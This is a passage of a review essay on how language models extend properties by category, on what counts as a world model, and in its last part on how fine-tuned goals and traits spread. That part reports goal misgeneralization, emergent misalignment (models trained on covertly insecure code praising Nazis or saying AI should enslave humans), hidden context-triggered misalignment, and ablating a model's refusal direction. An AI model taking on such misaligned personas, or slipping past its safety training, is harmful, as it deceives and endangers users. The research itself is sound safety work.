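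The failure fits the theory of Saxe and colleagues. In their network, a new property spreads between things with similar internal representations, and the representations become similar as the network learns to predict the same features for those things. In *Latent Taxonomies*, the target and its partner shared six properties, and the probe did spread. In the test by Lampinen and colleagues, a new category had only a single statement about its membership, which may not have been enough to make its representation resemble those of its relatives. The studies used different models and measures, so this is only a plausible explanation. To test it, researchers could give an invented animal between zero and six properties of its category, name the category in half the cases, and compare how much the properties and the name help a new fact spread.

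These considerations suggest that a model trained on a new fact about robins is more likely to extend the fact to sparrows if the model has already learned many properties that the two birds share, and if the training keeps supporting that knowledge. The model is unlikely to extend a single statement about a little-known bird to other birds. None of these training experiments tested whether models avoid extending accidental properties, so a fact that applies only to one robin could spread in the same way as a fact about its bones.

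Lampinen and colleagues also made fine-tuning generalize better by putting the documents in a model's prompt, asking it to write down what followed from them, and adding these conclusions to the training text. This improved the results on most types of question, often beyond what the prompt alone achieved. The improvement fits Mun and colleagues' finding that their small model used a generalization more flexibly after reading it in varied contexts than after reading it repeatedly. But the model in Lampinen and colleagues' study drew its conclusions while the facts were in its prompt, so the improvement doesn't show that fine-tuning alone would lead a model to apply a later fact about mammals to dogs and whales.

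## What the results say about world models

A network that sorts invented entities into pairs and groups of four has some internal record of how they are related. Researchers disagree about whether such a record is a world model, partly because, as *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out, the term has no precise definition. In a broad sense, a world model is internal structure that represents things and their relations and supports inferences about new cases. Researchers who build agents usually mean something narrower. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model as a model that predicts how an environment changes over time and how those changes depend on an agent's actions.

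### Weaker and stronger senses

Even the broad definition of a world model covers both category structure and causal structure. A model has category structure if its activations reflect which things belong together, as with the invented tree that researchers recovered from OLMo 2. Causal structure is more demanding because it represents what causes what. GPT-4's ratings of the mop stories fit such a structure, since they fell when plastic bags replaced the cloth. A model could have either structure without using it. The best evidence of use comes from the swaps that changed models' answers about robins and orchids, although the swapped part mixed category membership with similarity.

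*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) turns such distinctions into tests. A network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a weighted sum, can recover the state of the world from its activations. The world model is learned if no equally simple function can recover that state from the input, and emergent if none can recover it from the output. It is causal if it determines some aspect of what the network does. The paper describes a 2017 experiment in which a network learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and one of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative reviews when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one.

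A world model must be learned, and this matters for kinds because a taxonomy in a model's word vectors may only reflect how often words occur together. Li and colleagues also don't accept accuracy as proof of a world model. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking it up in a table, and it would be odd to say that the table models the game.

### Association, causal knowledge or similarity

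The psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argued in 2023 that language models pass on what people already know. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, Yiu says that models "can summarize conventional wisdom" but can't expand or improve it as a child can. Applied to projection, their argument implies that a model will seem to respect kinds because it reproduces patterns from the many sentences in which people have extended properties by kind. This account makes few assumptions and explains many of the results, including GPT-3's answers about the chicken turned into a worm and Gemini 1.5 Flash's trouble with new categories.

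The claim about innovation is out of date. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) credit ChatGPT-5.5-Pro with ideas that made their proofs possible, including a definition that they might not have found for some time. But a system could contribute to a proof and still extend the properties of birds by association, so this doesn't refute the narrower claim about projection.

*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) makes the best case that text can teach more than associations. Generations of speakers have packed useful abstractions into words. People who have no number words, for example, struggle to represent exact quantities. A simple statistic is enough to predict "morning" after "Good", but predicting recipes, arguments and scientific reports takes some grasp of what they are about. A powerful enough learner therefore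 recovers the structure that produced the text, including causal links that many researchers thought nobody could learn by passive observation. This view predicts results like GPT-4's ability to distinguish properties airplanes have because they are airplanes from properties that are merely common among them.

However, Lupyan and colleagues describe what the learner recovers as "the world through human eyes". Here they concede something to Yiu's side, because a learner could recover people's beliefs about tigers very well and still share all their mistakes.

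Others reject the choice between association and understanding because people, too, may only compare things, using very rich representations. Sloman's feature-based account of human reasoning already had no taxonomy. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such comparisons can do. The researchers gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. After 24 examples, it answered correctly 89% of the time. The distances between its internal representations of the concepts matched people's similarity ratings better than older word vectors did (correlations of 0.78 and 0.46). Among 67 models, those with a similar arrangement of concepts tended to do better at other language and reasoning tasks.

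The same distances predicted only 52% of people's choices of the odd one out among three things, where guessing would give 33%, so much of human judgment remains unexplained. A fixed set of distances also can't explain the crossover with chickens, tigers and hawks. A supporter of the distance account has to add that the property changes which features count, and then explain where those changes come from, for which knowledge of causes is an obvious candidate.

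### What a model falls back on

Most of the evidence in this dispute consists of answers that more than one side can explain. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed a method called the inductive bias probe, which tests what structure a trained model relies on when it has to extend something new from a few examples. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalizations over others that fit the same data. In the board game Othello, where different orders of moves can lead to the same board, the probe works like this:

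1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a model that has already learned to predict Othello moves on 100 labelled sequences of moves.
3. Record which labels the model gives to other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned models.

If the model relies on the board, two sequences that produce the same board should always get the same label, and sequences that produce different boards should get the same label only by chance. The probe needs both checks because a model that gave every sequence the same label would pass the first but fail the second.

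This is close to a projection test. The random label is a blank property, the board stands in for the kind, and the order of moves is like an animal's appearance. The probe tests whether the model extends the label to everything of the same kind and to nothing else. But unlike in the tests with bones and paint, every label depends on the board, so the probe can't show whether a model knows which properties to extend.

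In the best-known result, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' positions, which it did almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). According to Newton, a planet's next position follows from its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers invented 100 quantities that depended on this state in a simple way and fine-tuned a copy of the model on a few examples of each. The fine-tuned models often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in similar states.

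The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force of gravity, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. On five samples it found five different formulas. None of them was Newton's, and three didn't depend on distance. The search found the right formula every time when it used predictions from a comparison program that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

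Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it made up a new law for each sample. This goes too far, because the samples were all drawn at random from one fine-tuned model's predictions. If no simple formula fits those predictions, the search for one may well return a different poorly fitting formula for each sample. The result does show that the model's predictions followed no simple law like Newton's.

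The main test may also be unfair. Planets in its simulations don't pull on one another, so a planet's path contains almost no information about its own mass, and even an ideal learner couldn't work it out. But the results were still poor when the researchers used pairs of bodies with similar masses and gave the models some of the answers for each test orbit.

The Othello results are harder to interpret. The transformer's preferred moves were legal 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. It was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. So it seems to have grouped positions partly by what mattered for predicting moves.

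Vafa and colleagues report that models with better probe scores also learned other tasks about the board more easily, but they give the correlations without plus or minus signs. When recalculated from the published scores, the correlations between probe scores and accuracy are negative, from −0.48 to −0.96, mainly because an untrained network had by far the highest combined probe score. Learning to predict moves raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% at judging which colour has more tiles, while its probe scores stayed the same or fell, so it had evidently learned something useful about the board that the probe did not detect.

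Vafa and colleagues tried a small version of the orbit test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that these ten values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor. This is weak evidence about current models, because the test used only five solar systems and newer models have replaced these three. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa describes the question as "have they done it so far?" and makes no claim about what AI can ever do.

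### Kepler's model and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, offer an explanation for the failure. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found only an imprecise map of space, without the accurate distances a network needs to calculate gravity.

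They gave their own transformers coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the inputs during training so that the networks learned to recover from small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. The table shows how well weighted sums of the activations recovered two types of quantity, with 1 meaning perfect recovery.

| Past positions available | Shape of the ellipse | Force of gravity |
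|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The network given a long history of positions fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done, while the network given only two positions calculated something like Newton's force. The first network predicted orbits more accurately, so better prediction did not mean a deeper model. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the second would work in situations unlike its training data.

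So a network that lacks Newton's model may still have another one. But in Li and colleagues' terms, these results show only that the networks contain the quantities, because nobody changed the activations to see whether the predictions changed. The score of 0.999 is also less surprising than it looks. Over a short interval, the force is roughly proportional to the sum of the previous and next positions minus twice the current one, so a network that has the first two positions and accurately predicts the next has almost calculated the force. A stronger test would apply Vafa's probe to both networks and see which extends a new quantity as Newton's laws require.

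*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta and Leslie, 2025) suggests that a more accurate world model helps a network benefit from later training. Gupta and Leslie trained some transformers to predict the state of a Rubik's Cube as well as the next move. These transformers represented the cube more accurately than the others and improved more when later trained by trial and error, especially on harder cubes.

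### From humanlike answers to a model of the world

Even if a language model extended properties to new cases exactly as people do, it might not have an accurate model of the world. People make mistakes, such as the inclusion fallacy, and a language model can match people's conclusions, including the mistaken ones, by learning from their writing what they tend to conclude. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) similarly distinguishes models that only reproduce the relation between inputs and outputs from models that also describe the mechanism behind it.

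The contravariance principle is a reason to think that matching behaviour can reveal a shared mechanism. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) uses the principle to mean that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so two systems that both succeed are more likely to work alike. Many different programs could learn that robins resemble sparrows, but far fewer could also handle cases involving livers, hunting, paint, albino blackbirds and rebuilt coffeepots.

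Yamins and Nayebi proved a version of this for certain neural networks. Suppose two networks do the same task, and simple linear functions translate the activations of one into those of the other at two successive layers. Then individual units in the earlier layer must match too:

share of units that match ≥ m / d

Here *d* is the number of units in the layer and *m* is the smallest number the task requires. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires 800, at least 80% of them have a counterpart in the other network. Each unit bends its input at a certain point, for example by turning negative numbers into zero, and applying a linear function leaves the location of that bend detectable. Under further conditions, a match at the last layer implies matches at the earlier ones.

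The proof assumes that the networks have no redundant units and that training doesn't lead them to rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks and brains meet these conditions. The theorems also compare systems that do the same task, but children don't learn about tigers the way language models do, by predicting billions of sentences. Yamins and Nayebi distinguish their principle from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks with different tasks become somewhat alike because they learn about the same world. That hypothesis fits people and language models better, but the evidence for it is mostly experimental and the expected resemblance is much weaker.

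The planet example shows how the principle can mislead if the task is too easy. Both of Liu's networks predicted orbits, but one represented ellipses more accurately and the other was better at representing forces. Predicting the paths of three bodies of similar mass would be harder, because those paths are generally not ellipses. Projection tests with a few dozen familiar animals are probably more like predicting a single planet's orbit.

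### A test that could separate the positions

The three positions predict different answers when what people say, what things look like and what causes a property all conflict. In an invented example, researchers train a model on text about an island where some animals taste bitter. In most of the text, villagers say that blue animals are bitter. A smaller part contains feeding records, in which animals of every sort become bitter when they eat a certain berry and lose the bitterness when they stop. Most of the bitter animals happen to have long ears, short legs and a striped tail. The text never states that the berries cause the bitterness. The researchers then ask the model whether three new animals are bitter.

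| New animal | Repeats what people say | Uses overall resemblance | Follows causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, looks otherwise unlike the bitter animals, eats grass | Yes | No | No |
| Brown, looks otherwise like the bitter animals, eats grass | No | Yes | No |
| Brown, looks unlike the bitter animals, eats the berries | No | No | Yes |

The researchers should also ask the model what the villagers would say about each animal. If it predicts their answer correctly but gives a different answer itself, it has separated the world from people's descriptions of it. To test whether the model uses what it has learned about diet, they could swap the part of its activations that carries this information. If it does, the swap should change its answer about taste but not its answer about the number of toes.

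A supporter of the similarity account could reply that diet counts for more when the question is about taste. The text should therefore include another property, such as the number of toes, that goes with body shape and not with diet. A fixed measure of similarity can't predict both properties correctly. If the model's measure shifts with the property in the way the causes require, the similarity and causal accounts predict the same answers, and we could distinguish them only by examining the model's internal calculations.

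## How far trained goals and traits spread

Whether the island animals are bitter doesn't depend on what a model concludes about them. Developers also train behaviours into models, and they want each behaviour to extend to some new situations but not others. An assistant that learns to refuse a burglar who asks how to pick a lock should also refuse one who asks how to disable an alarm, but it should help a locksmithing student.

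This resembles projecting a property, with the training cases as the premises, the trained behaviour as the property and the new situation as the conclusion. Where the behaviour carries over depends on how the model groups situations. A model that groups the burglars together because both plan a theft can get all three requests right, but one that groups requests by whether they mention locks will refuse the student and may help with the alarm.

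### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known early examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game with enemies and obstacles in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still coped with the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

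This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal that also fitted its training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" fitted every training level equally well, just as "green" and "grue" fit every emerald examined so far.

A success rate can hide the problem, because an agent that isn't seeking the coin may still run into it on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got 59.13% of the randomly placed coins, while a baseline agent got 55.50%. The trained agent didn't seek out the coin, so the small difference may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

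When Langosco and colleagues added a few contrasting cases by placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea to systems trained in other ways. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each of which included questions to a user about two unknown values. When the expression was 6 + 2, the model produced the question "What's 6?" before answering. The instructions were to give the value once all the variables were known, but the examples also fitted the rule "ask at least one question first".

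These systems are now mainly of historical interest, but Shah and colleagues' definition still applies to current ones. It requires that a system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation but behave in a way that fits some other goal. The system doesn't have to represent a goal or want anything.

### Insecure code and outdated birds

Training a language model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Some praised Nazi ideology or asserted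 that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. For GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. This suggests that what spread was something about an assistant that secretly harms its user, rather than the insecure code as such.

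The spread need not involve harm. In late 2025, Jan Betley and others studied what they call weird generalization by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model took on the manner of someone from the nineteenth century on subjects well beyond birds, and that the effect was much weaker in models with public weights. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat) reports that training on 200 dry economics questions with left- or right-leaning answers shifted a model's political views on distant topics. Training on a preference for country music had similar effects.

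### A character as a kind

The coin agents extended one trained behaviour, running to the right, to new levels. In emergent misalignment, GPT-4o praised Nazis, which nobody had trained it to do. This seems to involve two steps. Training on insecure code may lead a model to write as a certain sort of character would, and then to show that character's other traits. Similarly, someone who sees only an animal's striped coat may decide that it is a tiger and then expect it to have claws. Both cases are closer to property inheritance than to extending a property from one robin to the next.

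In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for such characters inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect isn't specific to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned models on wrong answers. Every area produced broad misalignment. When someone needed money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

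They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set:

1. They measured how active each of 2.1 million features was before and after fine-tuning, using questions likely to bring out misalignment, and picked 1,000 candidates that had become more active.
2. They added each candidate to the original model's activations to see whether this caused misalignment.
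3. They subtracted the most effective ones from the misaligned models to see whether this reduced it.
4. They looked up which texts activate the ten features that had the most influence.

The strongest of these, named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because this makes the training answers more probable. Those characters then affect answers on other subjects too.

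On this account, a character is much like a kind in that its many traits go together for a common reason. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of the features that control misalignment in four open models. They searched a million web documents for passages connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the account, but it doesn't show that models trained without these stories would be immune to misalignment.

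*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat models like people, and proposes studying the spread as ordinary generalization that depends on how similar the model's representations of the data are. This disagreement resembles the one over whether children reason by category or by similarity. Experiments that add or subtract features show that the features affect behaviour, but a feature that researchers call a persona could also be a set of resemblances among texts. The control in which the insecure code was requested rules out only a similarity account based on the code alone, since the code was the same and the results differed.

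Some papers also question how common the effect is and how well researchers measure it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment scores change substantially with the judge or the threshold, and that they don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. These problems make individual percentages unreliable, but they cast less doubt on the finding that the effects of narrow training can spread, which many teams have reproduced with different data.

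### What changes the reach

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested whether one can calculate the spread in advance. They trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on other subjects. They also trained models to flatter users. For each pair of subjects, the rates lay close to a single line across models and most training settings:

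Φ⁻¹(rate on new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour carries over. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so these settings reduced the spread only by weakening the trained behaviour.

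Changing which layers were trained changed the slope β. For medical advice and do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.63 with only the first three layers trained and 0.37 with only the last three. The table uses these slopes with an invented α of −0.5 in both cases.

| Unsafe medical advice | Unsafe DIY advice, first layers trained | Unsafe DIY advice, last layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
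| 84% | 55% | 45% |
| 98% | 79% | 60% |

Flattery, by contrast, appeared about as often on new subjects as on the trained one, whichever layers the researchers trained. How far a trait spreads therefore depends on the trait as well as on the subjects, just as a bone found in one animal is more likely to be found in others than a smear of paint is.

The line has limited use for prediction. When the researchers predicted a model's rates from those of the other four, the median R² was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. A tester also has to measure a new subject in some models before drawing its line, so the method can't predict a spread to an untested subject.

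Stopping training early is another possible remedy, but the evidence conflicts. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appears after the model has nearly finished learning its task. In their medical experiments, stopping early avoided the spread of untruthfulness in 67% of cases. But Betley and colleagues followed a Qwen coding model through training and found that misalignment grew while the model was still getting better at writing insecure code, so stopping early would also have cut short its learning of the task.

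Mixing in good examples seems to limit the spread. In the OpenAI experiments, broad misalignment appeared only when at least 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that the usual test questions can miss the misalignment that remains. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Its answers were also fine when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

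The safe recipes led the model to project the harmful behaviour to topics involving the sea rather than to recipes. Anyone testing such a model has to guess where the behaviour stops. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. When the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code.

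Further training on good examples also left some misalignment in place. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment on 44 general questions by training on 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation and still found misaligned answers when a question contained cues related to code.

Contrasting examples can widen the spread. Clarke and colleagues repeated the experiment with outdated bird names on two small open models, and linked the old names to one user's name. Trained on the old names alone, the models answered that user in a nineteenth-century manner at most 10% of the time. When the training data also included current bird names for other users, the rate rose above 70% for the first user, on subjects unrelated to birds, but stayed low for everyone else. The researchers suggest that a model trained only on old names treats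 them as part of the task of naming birds, and that adding current names for other users rules out the task as the cause and leaves the user.

The reason given for a behaviour also affects how far it spreads. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks. This works on ordinary questions, but *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that telling such a model "You write secure code" could bring the misalignment back, even though the model had learned to do the opposite. Dubiński and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4.1, after training on insecure code for educational purposes, gave misaligned answers when the question mentioned such a purpose. A stated reason narrows the spread, but the model may respond to its wording more than its meaning. In some settings, the problem was smaller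 when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning.

### People, animals and AI systems

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested whether a model that learns concern for animals extends it to people. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand synthetic documents that presented concern for animal welfare as normal and successful, and trained a comparison model on similarly produced documents about urban density. The documents about animals never mentioned people, yet the model trained on them showed more compassion towards people than the comparison model did (p = .007).

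The documents often used phrases such as "sentient beings", which already covers people, so the model may have applied a rule about that broader category rather than reasoned from animals to people. In a related experiment, models trained on animal welfare answered every control question correctly, showing no concern for things that only resemble sentient beings. The test of compassion towards people had only 15 questions, and another model graded the answers on the main animal test. Further training on unrelated instructions weakened the concern for animals.

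In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) studied training that discourages a model from claiming to have a mind. They asked three small models to rate, from 0 to 10, how much of a mind various beings have. They then removed the direction in the models' activations that normally leads them to refuse harmful requests, to estimate what the models would have said without safety training. The table also shows the average answers of 500 people.

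| Being | Normal model | Safety direction removed | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 1.86 |
| Nature, apart from animals | 2.26 | 4.33 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | – |

The ratings rose for everything, though the small increase for humans could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training aimed at a model's claims about itself also makes it attribute less mind to other non-human things. If so, the models extended the lesson to non-humans in general but not clearly to humans, and the clearest error concerns animals, to which the normal models attribute far less mind than people do.

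However, the researchers didn't ask these questions of a model that had never had safety training. They did compare the activations of Llama 3 8B before and after it was trained to be an assistant, and found that this training turned the direction for attributing minds further away from the safety direction. But the training also taught the model to follow instructions, so safety training may not be the only cause. Removing the safety direction might make a model more agreeable in general, although the result for humans counts against this. Removing the direction also moved the ratings for chatbots, technology and nature further from people's answers, so the normal models were not too sceptical about everything.

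In *Consciousness Cluster*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 600 examples to say that it is conscious while still calling itself an AI. Afterwards, the model also said that AI systems in general deserve moral consideration, and it expressed empathy towards humans more often. It thus went from a claim about itself to a view about AI systems, but the published summary doesn't report whether its view of animals changed.

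None of these experiments compared different reasons for the same rule. Researchers could do this by training two copies of a model to refuse to help anyone spray paint on a dog. One copy's training examples would explain that the paint would distress the dog, and the other's that the dog belongs to someone else. The table shows what each copy should do if it extends the rule according to the reason it was trained on.

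| What the user wants to paint | Reason: distress | Reason: ownership |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour's horse | Refuse | Refuse |
| A wild fox | Refuse | Help |
| A neighbour's fence | Help | Refuse |
| The user's own fence | Help | Help |

A model that goes only by resemblance to dogs would refuse to help with the fox in both cases. Adding an abandoned robot dog would show whether the first copy treats a machine as something that can feel distress. The fox and the fence, like the chickens, tigers and hawks, require the model to change its grouping when the reason changes. But a real assistant already has other rules about animals and property, so the researchers should compare each copy with the model as it was before training.

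### Where the comparison breaks down

How far a trained goal should extend depends on what its designers wanted, whereas whether robins have a certain bone depends only on robins. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is an error if the designers wanted lines, but a success if they wanted yellow things. The training fit both goals, so even an ideal learner could only have guessed which one was intended.

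Language models have more evidence to draw on, because they are trained on a great deal of text about what people usually want. An assistant that learns to refuse to help burglars could infer that the rule shouldn't apply to locksmiths. But if designers disagree about a case or never thought about it, no further facts about the world would determine how far the model should extend the rule.

Reinforcement learning also differs from being told a fact. A reward doesn't specify what it is for, and it affects only the actions the agent tries. The coin agents had two parts, one that chose actions and one that predicted rewards, and each learned a different stand-in for the coin. So a system may not have a single way of grouping situations that determines everything it does. Even so, reinforcement learning may differ less from other training in language models. Wang and colleagues rewarded the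 reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers in narrow areas, and it too became broadly misaligned. Because a reward carries much less information than thousands of written answers, they suggest that the training drew on something the model already represented.

Finally, a model can classify a situation correctly and still act wrongly. It may say that a locksmithing student has a good reason to ask about locks, then refuse the student's request. A model's answer is enough to show whether it has extended a fact to a new case, but whether it has extended a goal or trait depends on how it acts.

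### What a projection test could predict

There is some evidence that a model's existing groupings affect how training spreads. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. In the experiments with invented entities, new facts likewise spread mainly to things the model already represented as alike.

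A direct test would compare a model's predictions of how a behaviour spreads with how it spreads when the same model is trained on it. Before any fine-tuning, researchers would describe an assistant that gives unsafe advice about medicine and ask the model how likely this assistant is to give unsafe advice about each of 20 other subjects. They would do the same for flattery and for a harmless habit, such as ending every answer with a rhyme. They would then train a separate copy of the model on each behaviour and measure where it appears. If the predictions matched the measured ranking of the subjects and the measured differences between the three behaviours, projection tests could help developers decide what to check first.

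The predictions might be wrong even if the model extends facts to new cases well. Gemini 1.5 Flash drew different conclusions from the same facts depending on whether they were in its prompt or it had been fine-tuned on them, so a model's answers about another assistant may be a poor guide to how training changes its own behaviour. The test also couldn't show developers how far a behaviour should spread, or how much damage it would do in the wrong place. It would cover only the subjects on the list, and a list with road trips but no fishing trips would have missed the misaligned answers from the model trained on poisonous fish recipes.
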